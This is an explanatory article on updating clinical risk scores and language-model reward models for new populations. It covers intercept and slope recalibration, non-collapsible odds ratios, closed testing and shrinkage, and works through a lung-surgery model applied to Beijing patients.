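# Transferring Risk and Reward Scoring Models to New Users and Tasks

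## Scores, kinds of shift, and the parameters that can be held fixed

A scoring model is a fitted function that gives each case a number used to predict, rank or decide. The number may be a patient's risk of dying within a month or a rating of how good a language model's answer is. Developers fit the model on one set of people or tasks (the source) and often want to use it later on another (the target), such as patients in a different country, questions on a new subject, or users with other tastes. Fitting a new model from scratch requires target data that may not exist yet, and it discards the information in the source data. A common compromise is to keep some of the fitted parameters and re-estimate the others from the available target data.

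Which parameters can be held fixed depends on what has changed between source and target. Medical statisticians developed much of the vocabulary for this using models small enough to write on one line and outcomes that are eventually observed. Most of it also applies to the reward models that AI developers use to rate and train language models. However, the intercept, the easiest parameter to re-estimate in medicine, has no effect in reward models.

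### The two formulas

A risk model is a scoring model whose output is the probability of a bad outcome. The standard form is logistic regression:

logit(p) = a + b·x

Here p is the probability, x is the list of inputs (age, sex, test results), b holds one weight for each input, and a is the intercept. The left side is the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which ranges from minus infinity to plus infinity and is zero when p is one half. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), converts log-odds z back into a probability.

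*Intercept Adjustment*, a tutorial for the statistics package predtools, gives a small example model of disease recurrence, fitted to 500 patients. The intercept is −1.73. Each year of age adds 0.0052 to the log-odds, a sex code of 1 adds 0.56, a second disease adds 1.09, and a severity code of 1 subtracts 0.56.

A 60-year-old with sex coded 1, severity coded 0 and no other disease has log-odds of about −0.86, which is a risk of 30%. A second disease adds 1.09 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about three and raises the risk to 56%.

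A reward model is a scoring model that rates the behaviour of an AI system. Its developers usually fit it to human comparisons: an annotator sees a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. Since nobody supplies a numerical rating, the developers need an assumption that links ratings to choices, and the usual one bears the names of Bradley and Terry:

P(answer 1 preferred) = σ(r1 − r2)

The rewards r1 and r2 come from a neural network that reads the prompt and one answer at a time. When the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% probability of being preferred. A gap of 1 raises the probability for the higher-scoring answer to 73%, and a gap of 2 raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the network to minimise the average of −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected) over the collected pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic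 regression on reward differences, so the two families are closely related. The Bradley–Terry assumption is still strong. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it requires that preferences be transitive, that a single number capture them, and that it not matter which annotator judged which pair. Real annotators often violate these conditions.

### Ranking well and being right

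Discrimination is how well the scores rank cases. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which medical papers also call the AUC or C-statistic. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the event scored higher than a randomly chosen patient who did not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the event.

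A model can discriminate well without being calibrated, and vice versa. If a model gives every patient half of their true risk, it ranks patients as well as possible, but every probability is wrong. If it gives every patient the population's average risk, its probabilities are calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5. For a reward model, discrimination means picking the answer that people prefer, and calibration means, for example, that people choose answer 1 in about 73% of the pairs where the model gives it a 73% probability. Calibration does not apply to a single reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that only the difference between two rewards has a probabilistic meaning, and that using a single reward as a confidence level requires first fitting another layer to convert it.

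### Three kinds of shift

Let x be the inputs and y the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). The source and target can differ in the distribution of inputs, P(x), in how often the event happens, P(y), or in the relationship between x and y.

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but P(y | x), the distribution of the outcome given the inputs, stays the same. For example, a hospital starts to admit older patients, but a patient of a given age and condition has the same risk as before.

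In prevalence shift, also called label shift, the outcome becomes more or less common, but the distribution of features among cases with a given outcome, P(x | y), stays fixed. During a flu epidemic, for example, more of the people in a waiting room have flu, but those who have it show the usual symptoms.

Under concept shift, the outcome probability or preference for the same input changes. For example, a new drug might halve mortality among patients with the same recorded measurements as earlier patients, or a new group of users might prefer the shorter of two answers where the old group preferred the longer.

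These kinds of shift overlap. A prevalence shift also changes the risk for a given input, though in a very regular way, and a change in the mix of patients usually changes the event rate. If a hospital admits older patients and age is in the model, the average prediction rises along with the event rate, and the model needs no correction.

*Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh, 2021) explains when a model can be used unchanged under covariate shift. P(y | x) must be the same in both populations, and every kind of patient found in the target must have had some chance of appearing in the source. If the model also has the correct form, the fit from the source data is already the best available for the target. A model of the wrong form may fit the target poorly. For example, a straight line fitted to a curved relation follows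 the curve where source patients were concentrated, and the target patients may lie elsewhere. The remedy is to refit the model on the source data, weighting each patient in proportion to the odds, given x, of belonging to the target rather than the source. This requires inputs from the target but no outcomes, which is useful when outcomes take years to observe. However, inputs alone cannot show whether P(y | x) is the same in both populations.

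### The ladder of re-estimation

The options are ordered from leaving the old model unchanged to building something close to a new one. In the table, z is the old model's score on the log-odds scale, z = a + b·x.

| Step | What the owner re-estimates | What stays fixed | Target data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | The whole model | None to use it; labelled cases to check it |
| Decision threshold | The score above which someone acts | Every score | Scores alone, to set how many cases lie above it; outcomes too, to set how many events lie above it |
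| Intercept | a | All weights | The target prevalence, or labelled cases with their old scores |
| Intercept and common slope | a, and one multiplier for all weights | The weights relative to each other | Labelled cases with their old scores, preferably several hundred |
| Selected weights | a, the multiplier, and corrections to a few weights | The remaining weights relative to each other | Labelled cases with old scores and the inputs in question |
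| All weights | a and every b | The choice of inputs | Labelled cases with every input, in numbers near those for a new model |
| New features | Weights for added inputs, and as many old ones as the data allow | Often the old score, as one input among others | Labelled cases that also record the new inputs |

Recalibration re-estimates the intercept, or the intercept and one common slope, while model revision re-estimates individual weights. Feng, in *Updating risk prediction models*, a course lecture at the University of California, San Francisco, treats the choice among these steps as a trade-off between bias and variance. The target sample is typically smaller than the original, so each additional parameter estimated from it adds noise, but any parameter held fixed keeps whatever error it has in the new setting.

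The threshold and the intercept are more alike than the table suggests, because changing either one can produce the same yes-or-no decisions. If a clinic acts on every patient whose updated risk exceeds t, and the update adds a constant α to the log-odds, then the clinic acts exactly when the old score z exceeds logit(t) − α. This is the same as keeping the old score and moving the threshold. The two changes differ when someone reads the probability itself, to inform a patient or to weigh harms against benefits.

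### Why a new intercept is enough after a prevalence shift

Bayes' rule, written in odds, says that for a case with inputs x

P(y=1 | x) / P(y=0 | x) = [P(x | y=1) / P(x | y=0)] × [P(y=1) / P(y=0)]

The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more typical x is of cases with the event than of cases without it. The second is the odds of the event before anyone looks at x. A pure prevalence shift leaves P(x | y) alone by definition, so the likelihood ratio is the same in source and target. Write π_S and π_T for the two prevalences, take logarithms on both sides, and subtract the source equation from the target equation. The likelihood ratio drops out:

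logit p_T(x) − logit p_S(x) = logit(π_T) − logit(π_S)

The right side does not contain the inputs x, so every case moves by the same constant on the log-odds scale. In a logistic model, adjusting the intercept accounts for this shift, and the weights stay the same. If the prevalence falls from 25% to 20%, the odds fall from 1/3 to 1/4, so each patient's odds are multiplied by 3/4. A predicted risk of 50% becomes 43%, and one of 10% becomes 7.7%.

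The update requires only the disease's prevalence in the target population, not individual outcomes. The prevalence can come from a registry or from methods that estimate it without labels. The source model must also be calibrated, and the shift must be pure, meaning that prevalence changes but P(x | y) does not. If doctors in the target population catch the disease earlier, sick patients there have milder symptoms, so P(x | y=1) is different and no single constant can correct the scores.

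### The postoperative pain example

When owners do have outcomes from the target they can compare the average prediction with what happened. Janssen and colleagues did this with a model that predicts severe pain after surgery. In the sample on which they had fitted it, 62.0% of patients had severe pain. In a new sample from another hospital the model predicted 57.7% on average, and the observed figure was 36.1%. The model's inputs therefore accounted for roughly four points of the fall, and the other 22 or so came from something outside the model, perhaps a difference in how the hospitals treated pain. The correction took one line:

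[0.361 / (1 − 0.361)] / [0.577 / (1 − 0.577)] = 0.414

Multiplying every patient's odds by 0.414 is the same as adding log 0.414, or −0.88, to the intercept. A patient with an old risk of 80% has odds of 4, so the new odds are 4 × 0.414 = 1.66 and the new risk is 1.66 / 2.66, or about 62%. This adjustment greatly improved calibration, but 0.414 is only approximate.

The odds ratio is computed from two averages but applied to individuals, which is a problem because odds ratios are non-collapsible. Even if every patient has the same odds ratio (the conditional odds ratio), the ratio computed from population averages (the marginal odds ratio) generally differs from it. Daniel, Zhang and Farewell (2020), in *Making apples from oranges*, call this property well known but often misunderstood.

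Sadatsafavi, Tavakoli and Safari (2021), in *Minding non-collapsibility of odds-ratios when recalibrating risk prediction models*, show the effect with two equally large groups of patients. The true risks are 1/10 and 1/2, but the model predicts 1/7 and 3/5. In both groups the true odds are 2/3 of the predicted odds, so the correct odds ratio for the update is 2/3. The shortcut instead uses the odds ratio between the average observed risk, 30.0%, and the average predicted risk, 37.1%, which is 0.725. Applying this ratio to the two groups gives risks of 10.8% and 52.1%, which average 31.4%, still above the observed average. The shortcut always corrects too little. For a ratio below 1, the updated risk is a convex function of the old risk, so by Jensen's inequality the average of the updated risks is higher than the update of the average risk; for a ratio above 1, the inequality is reversed.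 The gap grows with the spread of the predictions, so it is largest for models with good discrimination.

This result differs from the one from Bayes' rule, where the ratio of two prevalence odds was exact, because the two calculations assume different things about the mix of patients. In the two-group example, half of the patients are low-risk before and after, and only their baseline risk changes. If prevalence had fallen from 37.1% to 30.0% through a pure prevalence shift, the low-risk share would have risen to 53.5%, and the correct risks would have been 10.8% and 52.1%, which are the values the factor of 0.725 gives. The ratio of target prevalence odds to source prevalence odds is therefore right for a pure prevalence shift but corrects too little when the mix stays the same. The pain calculation, which compares the observed rate with the average old prediction in the same new sample,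 corrects too little in both situations.

With individual records from the target nobody needs the shortcut. For each patient one computes the old log-odds z and fits

logit(p) = α + z

to the observed outcomes, with the multiplier of z held at 1. A variable treated in this way is an offset, and α is the only free parameter. Maximum likelihood chooses the α at which the average of σ(α + z) over the target patients equals the observed event rate. The averaging comes after each patient's own risk has moved, so the marginal ratio never enters. *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality* follows this procedure for hospital deaths of children in resource-limited settings: the fitted α goes onto the intercept of the original model, and the weights stay as they were.

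Sadatsafavi and colleagues' other case, a model of flare-ups in chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), shows how much the difference matters. They corrected the model on 571 patients without earlier flare-ups, a group whose risk it overestimated. The offset regression gave an odds ratio of 0.358 and the shortcut gave 0.403. For owners who have only summary figures, they derive a better approximation that also uses the variance of the predicted risks. It gave 0.362. For the pain model, they used it to estimate a ratio of about 0.375, though they had to read the variance off a published plot. That ratio would lower the prediction for the patient at 80% to 60% instead of 62%. A difference of two percentage points will rarely change a treatment, but the error is systematic and easy to avoid. *Marginal versus conditional odds ratios when updating risk prediction models*, the Respiratory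 Evaluation Sciences Program's summary of the published version, advises against the shortcut wherever individual data exist.

### What recalibration cannot change

Adding a slope to the update gives logit(p) = α + βz. A fitted β below 1 means that the old predictions were too extreme, which is common when a model was fitted to few patients. With α = 0 and β = 0.7, a risk of 88% shrinks to 80%. The update preserves the ranking of patients for any positive β. If z_i > z_j, then α + βz_i > α + βz_j, and because the logistic function is increasing, patient i also gets the higher new probability. The AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it does not change.

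The pain model's AUROC was 0.71 in the development hospital and 0.65 in the new one, and it stayed at 0.65 after the intercept update. Similarly, in *Individual participant data validation of the PICNICC prediction model for febrile neutropenia*, which tested a model for infections in children with cancer, re-estimating the slope did not change the C-statistic. A model that ranks patients poorly in its new setting will still do so after any amount of recalibration, even if its probabilities become accurate.

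The result holds when everybody shares one intercept. *ACCEPT 3.0*, a recent update of the same COPD model for worldwide use, has a separate intercept for each country and one slope for all countries. Patients keep their order within a country but not necessarily across countries, so discrimination in the pooled population can change.

For a reward model the algebra has a different upshot. Replace each reward r by α + βr, and the Bradley–Terry probability becomes

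σ((α + βr1) − (α + βr2)) = σ(β(r1 − r2))

The intercept cancels, but the slope remains. It changes how confident the model is without changing which answer it prefers. For example, with β = 2, a 73% preference for an answer becomes 88%. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), a paper on personalising language models, makes the same point about scale. Its reward is a weighted sum, and the weights enter the likelihood only after division by a "temperature" that expresses how consistently people choose, so doubling both the weights and the temperature leaves every probability the same. The scale still matters for calibration. In that paper, the weights add up to 1 and the reward gap cannot exceed 1, so fixing the temperature at 1 would confine all probabilities to between 27% and 73%, however clear the preference.

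Many uses of a reward model depend only on how it orders answers. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that picking the best of several answers requires knowing the reward only up to a monotonic transformation, which preserves order. But comparisons fix the order only among answers to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* proves that adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt leaves every preference probability unchanged. The comparisons therefore can't establish whether a reward of 3 on one question is better than a reward of 2 on another, and they can't justify applying one cut-off to raw rewards across questions.

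Adjusting the intercept, the simplest repair for a risk model, has no effect on a reward model's comparisons, and rescaling the scores changes only the predicted strength of each preference. If new users prefer different answers, some weights have to change. One way to limit the refitting is to share a set of reward components among all users and fit only each user's weights on them.

### Changing the weights, and the data it takes

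Revision of selected weights builds on the old score instead of starting over. In Feng's formulation the new model is

logit(p) = α + βz + Σ γ_s x_s

where the sum runs over the inputs whose effect may have changed, and each γ_s is a correction to an old weight. If the owner does not know which inputs those are, a penalty on the size of the corrections can shrink most of them towards zero. The formula uses only the output of the old model, so it works for a model whose inner workings nobody can inspect. With a new input in the sum it also covers the top step of the ladder. Neural networks allow a variant that matters for reward models: keep the early layers, whose output is then a frozen representation of the input, and retrain only the last layer. That amounts to re-estimating all the weights of a small model whose inputs are the network's internal features.

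Suppose the old model gives two patients a risk of 30%, but their true risks in the target are 20% and 40%. Any function of the score gives both patients the same number, so these upper steps are sometimes unavoidable. *One Goodness-of-Fit Test Is Not Enough* (Ebrahim, El-Kotory and Hussein, 2026) bases a diagnostic procedure on this limit. It splits a risk model's misfit into four parts: the overall level, the spread of the risks, a curved relation between score and risk, and misfit among patients with equal scores. A new intercept corrects the first part, recalibration with a slope corrects the first two, and a flexible curve fitted to the score corrects the first three. Only revising the weights corrects the fourth. The procedure is to test for all four on target data, then make the update needed for the last part on this list that shows misfit.

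In their simulations with 1,000 patients, the procedure detected misfit among patients with equal scores in 96–100% of data sets. The widely used Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which groups patients by predicted risk, detected it in 46–58%. When the slope was wrong, the procedure always found the error, but in a third of the data sets it also reported a curved relation, mostly because a large slope error bends the curve of probabilities. The tests can also miss misfit among patients with equal scores when a model's predictions are far off in the new setting. Ebrahim and colleagues therefore advise splitting the target data, updating the model on one half and testing it again on the other.

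The size of the target sample limits all of this. By Ebrahim and colleagues' formula, detecting an average error of five percentage points in the overall level with 80% power takes about 630 patients if the average of p(1 − p) is 0.2. An older rule of thumb is to have 100 events and 100 non-events in a validation sample, but Debray, Collins and colleagues (2023) warn in *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* that even larger samples can give imprecise estimates.

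Updating only a few parameters can also make calibration worse. In *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, Ebrahim (2026) simulated patients with known true risks and recalibrated both logistic models and tabular foundation models, which are large pretrained networks that predict risks from a table of patients without any fitting. For models developed on 500 patients, recalibration on 100 more from the same population worsened calibration, in one scenario raising the average distance from the true risk from 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points. At an event rate of 10%, 100 patients have only about ten events, so the two recalibration parameters mostly reflect noise. Recalibrating on 500 patients largely avoided the harm, except for models developed on 3,000 patients, which had little miscalibration to correct.

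Recalibration helped more when the populations really differed. Ebrahim used stroke data from two populations, in which 80% and 55% of patients died or became dependent. Re-estimating the intercept and slope on 500 local patients cut the calibration error from 20–22 points to about 2, and using 100 patients gave part of that reduction. The foundation models handled the change in event rate no better than logistic regression did.

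Revising individual weights requires more data. In *Adaptation of Clinical Prediction Models for Application in Local Settings*, Kappen, Vergouwe and colleagues (2012) used data from 1,847 patients to update a model of nausea after surgery. They redefined one input, changed the weight of another and added a new one. Often the data support only limited changes. *Effect of model updating strategies* tested diabetes models from several countries on a mixed-ancestry population in South Africa. All of them needed smaller weights overall, which a common slope provides. Beyond that, likelihood-ratio tests showed no need to correct individual weights in the Cambridge and Kuwaiti models, while the Omani model needed changes to its weights for body mass index, waist size and family history. To choose among candidate updates, Feng recommends comparing them on held-out target data and taking the simplest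 one whose error is within a small margin of the best, such as one standard error.

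## A lung surgery risk score updated for Chinese patients

EuroLung1 is a logistic regression model that predicts a patient's risk of a heart or lung complication after surgery to remove part or all of a lung. Its developers fitted it to 47,960 operations in the European Society of Thoracic Surgeons database. In *External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested the model at a hospital in Beijing and then updated it in three ways: they re-estimated the intercept alone, then the intercept and a common slope, then every weight. They also printed all the coefficients, so a reader can calculate how each update changes a patient's predicted risk.

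The hospital's surgeons performed 1,924 lung resections between September 2018 and August 2019. Huang and colleagues left out 484 patients who did not meet the entry criteria, 128 whose tumours were not lung cancer and 227 with essential data missing. Of the remaining 1,085 patients, 91 (8.4%) had a complication under the European society's definition. Air leaks lasting more than five days accounted for 61 of the complications.

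These patients differed from the European ones in nearly every recorded respect. Their median age was 60, compared with 65 in Europe, and 39% were men, compared with 65% in Europe. The largest difference was in the type of surgery. In Beijing, 97.7% of patients had keyhole surgery and only 25 had a thoracotomy, in which the surgeon opens the chest, while 74% of the European patients had a thoracotomy.

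Huang and colleagues compared five published models:

- 2016E1, the full EuroLung1 model with eight predictors, had an AUROC of 0.694.
- 2019E1, a shorter version with five predictors from a larger European data set, had 0.688.
- aE1, which turns EuroLung1 into a sum of whole points, had 0.670.
- The age-adjusted Charlson index, a count of points for age and other illnesses that was designed to predict death within a year, had 0.600.
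- The Brunelli model, fitted to 1,062 patients in 2006, had 0.574.

Huang and colleagues chose to update 2016E1 because it ranked patients best but failed the Hosmer–Lemeshow calibration test (p < 0.01). The Charlson index and aE1 weren't candidates because they give points instead of probabilities. The Brunelli model ranked patients little better than chance, and recalibration can't improve a ranking. 2019E1 already passed the calibration test (p = 0.23), so a hospital that only wanted usable predictions could have used it unchanged.

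### Three updates and one patient

The table gives the coefficients Huang and colleagues report and the number of Beijing patients with each yes-or-no feature. Lung function here is ppoFEV1, the amount of air the patient is expected to be able to blow out in one second after the operation, as a percentage of the normal value.

| Predictor | Patients with it | Original | New intercept | New intercept and slope | All re-estimated |
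|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | – | −2.465 | −3.119 | −3.412 | −1.914 |
| Age, per year | – | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.035 | 0.017 |
| Male sex | 423 | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.666 | 0.906 |
| ppoFEV1, per percentage point | – | −0.015 | −0.015 | −0.020 | −0.028 |
| Thoracotomy | 25 | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.666 | −0.917 |
| Extended resection | 12 | 0.514 | 0.514 | 0.689 | 0.898 |
| Coronary artery disease | 59 | 0.231 | 0.231 | 0.309 | 0.365 |
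| Cerebrovascular disease | 23 | 0.371 | 0.371 | 0.497 | 1.449 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 5 | 0.152 | 0.152 | 0.204 | 1.543 |
| AUROC | – | 0.694 | 0.695 | 0.695 | 0.703 |

The new intercept is 0.654 lower than the old one, which multiplies every patient's predicted odds of complications by 0.52. The original model therefore predicted too many complications, an average of roughly 15% when calculated from these coefficients, compared with an actual rate of 8.4%. Adding a slope multiplies all the weights by about 1.34, which spreads the predictions further apart. Neither update can change how the model ranks patients, so the move from 0.694 to 0.695 is presumably rounding. Re-estimating every weight can change the ranking, but the rise to 0.703 is small compared with the width of the confidence interval, 0.644 to 0.762. Huang and colleagues also measured the 0.703 on the same patients they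 used to fit the weights, which overstates the refitted model's performance.

Part of the excess in predicted complications probably comes from an error in the full 2016 EuroLung formula as published, not from a difference between Chinese and European patients. *External validation of risk prediction scores* (Ponholzer, Chorazy and colleagues, 2022) applied the EuroLung formulas to 718 patients in Innsbruck, Austria, who were all scheduled for keyhole surgery. The full formula predicted complications in 20.85% of them, but 10.45% had one. A shorter formula, also dated 2016, predicted 11.45% for the same patients. Two formulas from the same data should agree much more closely on average. If the full formula is wrong, the new intercept corrects that error along with any real difference in Beijing.

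Take a 70-year-old man with a ppoFEV1 of 60%, none of the listed illnesses and a thoracotomy. The model codes men as 1 and women as 0, a thoracotomy as 1 and keyhole surgery as 0, and enters lung function as a percentage (60, not 0.6). His original log-odds are

−2.465 + 70 × 0.026 + 0.497 − 60 × 0.015 + 0.497 = −0.551

which is a risk of 37%. The same sum with the other columns gives the rest of the first row below. The second row is for a man who is identical except that he has keyhole surgery.

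| Operation | Original | New intercept | New intercept and slope | All re-estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thoracotomy | 37% | 23% | 30% | 8% |
| Keyhole surgery | 26% | 15% | 18% | 18% |

For the keyhole patient, the model with a new slope and the model with all new weights both give an 18% risk of a complication, because the changes in the re-estimated weights cancel out for him. For the thoracotomy patient, the same two models give 30% and 8%. The whole gap comes from the weight for opening the chest, which multiplies the odds of a complication by 1.6 in the original model and by 0.4 in the fully re-estimated one.

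### Is the thoracotomy weight real?

All the local information about that weight comes from 25 patients. At the cohort's average rate, about two of them would have a complication. If one did, and we ignore the other predictors, the odds ratio between open and keyhole surgery would be (1/24) / (90/970) = 0.45. That gives a weight of −0.80, close to the published −0.917. With two complications the weight would be −0.05, and with three it would be +0.41. One or two more complications would therefore have been enough to remove the change of sign.

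Huang and colleagues give no standard errors for the coefficients. If only one of the 25 patients had an event, the standard error would be about 1.03, and the 95% interval around −0.917 would run from about −2.9 to +1.1, with the original weight of 0.497 well within it. Small patient numbers could also explain the changes in the other weights. The weight for chronic kidney disease rose tenfold, from 0.152 to 1.543, based on five patients, and the weight for cerebrovascular disease nearly quadrupled based on 23.

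The difference in weights may still be real. Thoracotomy was the usual operation in the European data but the exception in Beijing, so its weight in Beijing depends heavily on which patients the surgeons chose for it. Weights can also differ because the outcomes differ, since predictors of air leaks may not predict pneumonia or an irregular heartbeat. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2016) lists differences in treatment, measurement and outcome definitions among the reasons a predictor's effect varies between settings.

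But surgeons who nearly always operate by keyhole would probably open the chest for the harder cases, which would make the weight for open surgery larger. In the Innsbruck cohort, surgeons had to convert 41 keyhole operations to open ones. Eight of those patients (20%) had complications, against 67 of the other 677 (10%). An unplanned conversion differs from a planned thoracotomy, and the difference in complications narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.063). But it is in the original direction, as are the weights in all the versions of EuroLung1 that Ponholzer and colleagues list, which range from 0.497 to 0.662. Noise is the better explanation, so nobody should tell the man in the example that his risk is 8%.

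The Beijing study also shows how much an intercept depends on what counts as an event. Another 94 patients had a build-up of fluid around the lung that was neither pus nor lymph, which the European definition leaves out. When Huang and colleagues counted it as a complication in a second analysis, the event rate doubled to 17%, and all three logistic models, including 2019E1, failed the calibration test. The researchers advise against the wider definition.

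### Choosing how much to re-estimate

The expected squared error from keeping an old weight is its squared distance from the true local weight (the squared bias). The expected squared error from re-estimating it is roughly the squared standard error (the variance). The standard error for the thoracotomy weight is about 1, so re-estimating it reduces the expected error only if the true weight in Beijing differs from 0.497 by more than about 1. The true odds ratio would then have to differ from the European one by a factor of nearly three.

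Every patient contributes to the estimate of the intercept, and its standard error is about 0.11. The correction of −0.654 is about six times as large, so there is little doubt that the intercept needed changing. A rough estimate from the spread of the predictors puts the slope's standard error near 0.27, so the slope of 1.34 is not clearly different from 1. The cohort therefore provides little support for changes beyond a new intercept.

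Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017), in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*, offer a formal way to make this choice. Their procedure uses likelihood ratio tests. Each test takes twice the difference in log-likelihood between the fully re-estimated model and a simpler one, and compares it with a chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of extra parameters. For a model with p weights the steps are:

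1. Test the fully re-estimated model against the original, with p + 1 degrees of freedom. If the result is not significant, keep the original and stop.
2. Test it against the model with only a new intercept, with p degrees of freedom. If the result is not significant, adopt the new intercept and stop.
3. Test it against the model with a new intercept and slope, with p − 1 degrees of freedom. If the result is not significant, adopt the recalibrated model. Otherwise adopt the fully re-estimated one.

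For 2016E1, with eight weights, the tests would have nine, eight and seven degrees of freedom. The order matters because a model owner who runs several separate tests and acts on any significant result will update too often. In simulations where the original model was correct, the closed procedure led to an update in 5–8% of samples, close to the intended 5%, with the highest rates in the smallest samples.

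Vergouwe and colleagues' prostate cancer example closely resembles the lung case. A model developed on clinical patients predicted which men had a slow-growing cancer that might not need treatment. In the clinical data, 20% of men had such a cancer, compared with 49% of 278 men from a screening programme, and the model's predictions for the screened men were far too low. Re-estimating all seven weights changed the weight for one biopsy grade from −0.30 to +0.37 and another weight from −0.05 to −1.74. The new model fit much better than the original (chi-squared 326, p < 0.001), but nearly all of the improvement came from the intercept. It did not fit significantly better than the original model with only a new intercept (chi-squared 7.3 on seven degrees of freedom, p = 0.40), so the procedure selected the intercept-only update.

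The refitted weights would also have done worse on new patients. Vergouwe and colleagues estimated this with bootstrap resampling, which repeats the fitting on samples drawn from the data. The fully refitted model had an estimated calibration slope of 0.86, meaning that its predictions would be too extreme. With only the first 100 patients, the slope was 0.76. The old weights had a slope of 1.01 and needed no correction.

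The procedure does not always choose the smallest update. For a model of death after brain injury, tested on 822 patients with 281 deaths, all three tests were significant and the procedure chose full re-estimation. Mortality was 34% in the new data and 24% in the old, but the model's inputs accounted for the difference, so the intercept was already right. Re-estimation raised the C-statistic only from 0.84 to 0.85 after correction for overfitting. When Vergouwe and colleagues drew smaller samples from the same patients, the procedure mostly kept the original model or recalibrated it. A non-significant result thus often means that the sample is too small to show a difference, and an owner who gathers more data may later get a different result.

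The same test can be repeated as data come in. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* applied it to a clinical model at 24 quarterly reviews. The test selected no change at 12 reviews, a new intercept at three, a new intercept and slope at four, and a full refit at five.

An update that changes more of the model needs more patients. In *Learning from drops*, Andueza, Villoslada-Blanco and colleagues (2026) distinguish the sample needed to develop a model from the one needed to validate it, where the aim is only to measure performance precisely. Estimating a new intercept takes little more data than validation, while re-estimating every weight is close to developing a new model. The Beijing cohort was small even for validation. It had 91 events, fewer than the 100 that Vergouwe, Steyerberg and colleagues (2005) suggest as a rule of thumb in *Substantial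 effective sample sizes were required for external validation studies*, and well below the 200 that Riley and colleagues cite for assessing calibration. Samples this small are common. In a review of 78 validation studies that Riley and colleagues describe, 46% had fewer than 100 events.

The 91 events are not spread evenly across the eight weights, so the average of about 11 events per weight can seem tolerable and hide the problem. Even a cohort ten times as large would have had only about 50 patients with kidney disease.

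### Shrinking new weights towards old ones

An owner does not have to choose between an old weight and a new one. Steyerberg, Borsboom and colleagues (2004), in *Validation and updating of predictive logistic regression models*, re-estimated individual weights and then shrank them towards their recalibrated values, the ones that come from a common slope. In its simplest form this is

final weight = recalibrated weight + k × (re-estimated weight − recalibrated weight)

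with k between 0 and 1. The noisier the new estimate, the smaller k should be. If the standard error is 1 and the owner expects true local weights to differ from the recalibrated ones by about 0.5, the best value is 0.5² / (0.5² + 1²) = 0.2. The thoracotomy weight then becomes 0.666 + 0.2 × (−0.917 − 0.666) = 0.35. It keeps its positive sign, and if all the other coefficients move by the same fraction, the man in the example has a risk of about 24%. Steyerberg and colleagues still preferred simple updates overall. They advise re-estimating individual weights only with a relatively large sample, and then only with shrinkage.

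Shrinkage does not guarantee better predictions in a given data set. Van Calster, van Smeden and colleagues, in *Regression shrinkage methods for clinical prediction models do not guarantee improved performance*, note that it improves predictions on average, and use simulations to examine how much its effect varies from sample to sample. The amount of shrinkage must also be estimated, usually from the same small sample.

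Newer methods apply the idea to several sources or several outcomes at once. *COMMUTE*, by Gu, Lee and Duan, starts with models that different institutions have fitted to their own patients. It uses target data to estimate a correction for each model and penalizes large corrections, so the result stays near the source model unless the target data support a larger change. The corrections are meant to prevent negative transfer, in which using a very different source makes the target model worse. Institutions that can share patient records contribute them to the final fit. The others send only their fitted model, once, and COMMUTE generates artificial patients from the corrected version. In a test on predicting extreme obesity from records at several American institutions, COMMUTE reached an AUROC of about 0.80, while the comparison methods ranged from 0.51 to 0.70.

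CORE-Cox, a method by Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Transfer Learning for Survival Risk Stratification in Data-Sparse Clinical Cohorts*, handles outcomes with a time attached, such as the date of a stroke. It builds on the Cox model, h(t | x) = h₀(t) exp(b·x), where h is the rate at which events occur at time t and h₀ is a baseline rate shared by everyone. For nine outcomes there are nine lists of weights, which form a matrix B with one column per outcome. CORE-Cox first fits this matrix to the large source population and requires it to have low rank, so that each column is a mixture of a few shared patterns. It then holds the source matrix fixed and estimates only a correction from the target:

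B_target = B_source + Θ

A penalty shrinks Θ towards zero, with its strength chosen by cross-validation on the target data. A very strong penalty gives the target model the source weights, and weakening it moves the weights towards those fitted to the target data alone.

Yu and colleagues tried this on two data sets, with White patients as the source and Asian patients as the target. UK Biobank, a British volunteer cohort, had 150,093 participants in the source and 2,534 in the target. Average discrimination across the nine outcomes, measured by the C-index (the AUROC's counterpart for survival data), was 0.733 for ordinary Cox models fitted only to the target and 0.766 for CORE-Cox. In MIMIC-IV, a database of American intensive care patients with 15,997 in the source and 672 in the target, the averages were 0.628 and 0.658, and CORE-Cox did better on every outcome except stroke. Using the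 source weights unchanged, or pooling everyone into one data set, worked well for some outcomes and badly for others.

An unpenalised model fitted to 672 patients is a weak baseline, so the comparison with unchanged transfer and pooling is more informative. Yu and colleagues evaluated only ranking, not calibrated probabilities, and say that the method needs further testing before anyone uses it for absolute risks or clinical decisions. The intensive care outcomes are diagnoses recorded during the same hospital stay, so they may include diseases that patients already had.

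### Child mortality models in Kenya

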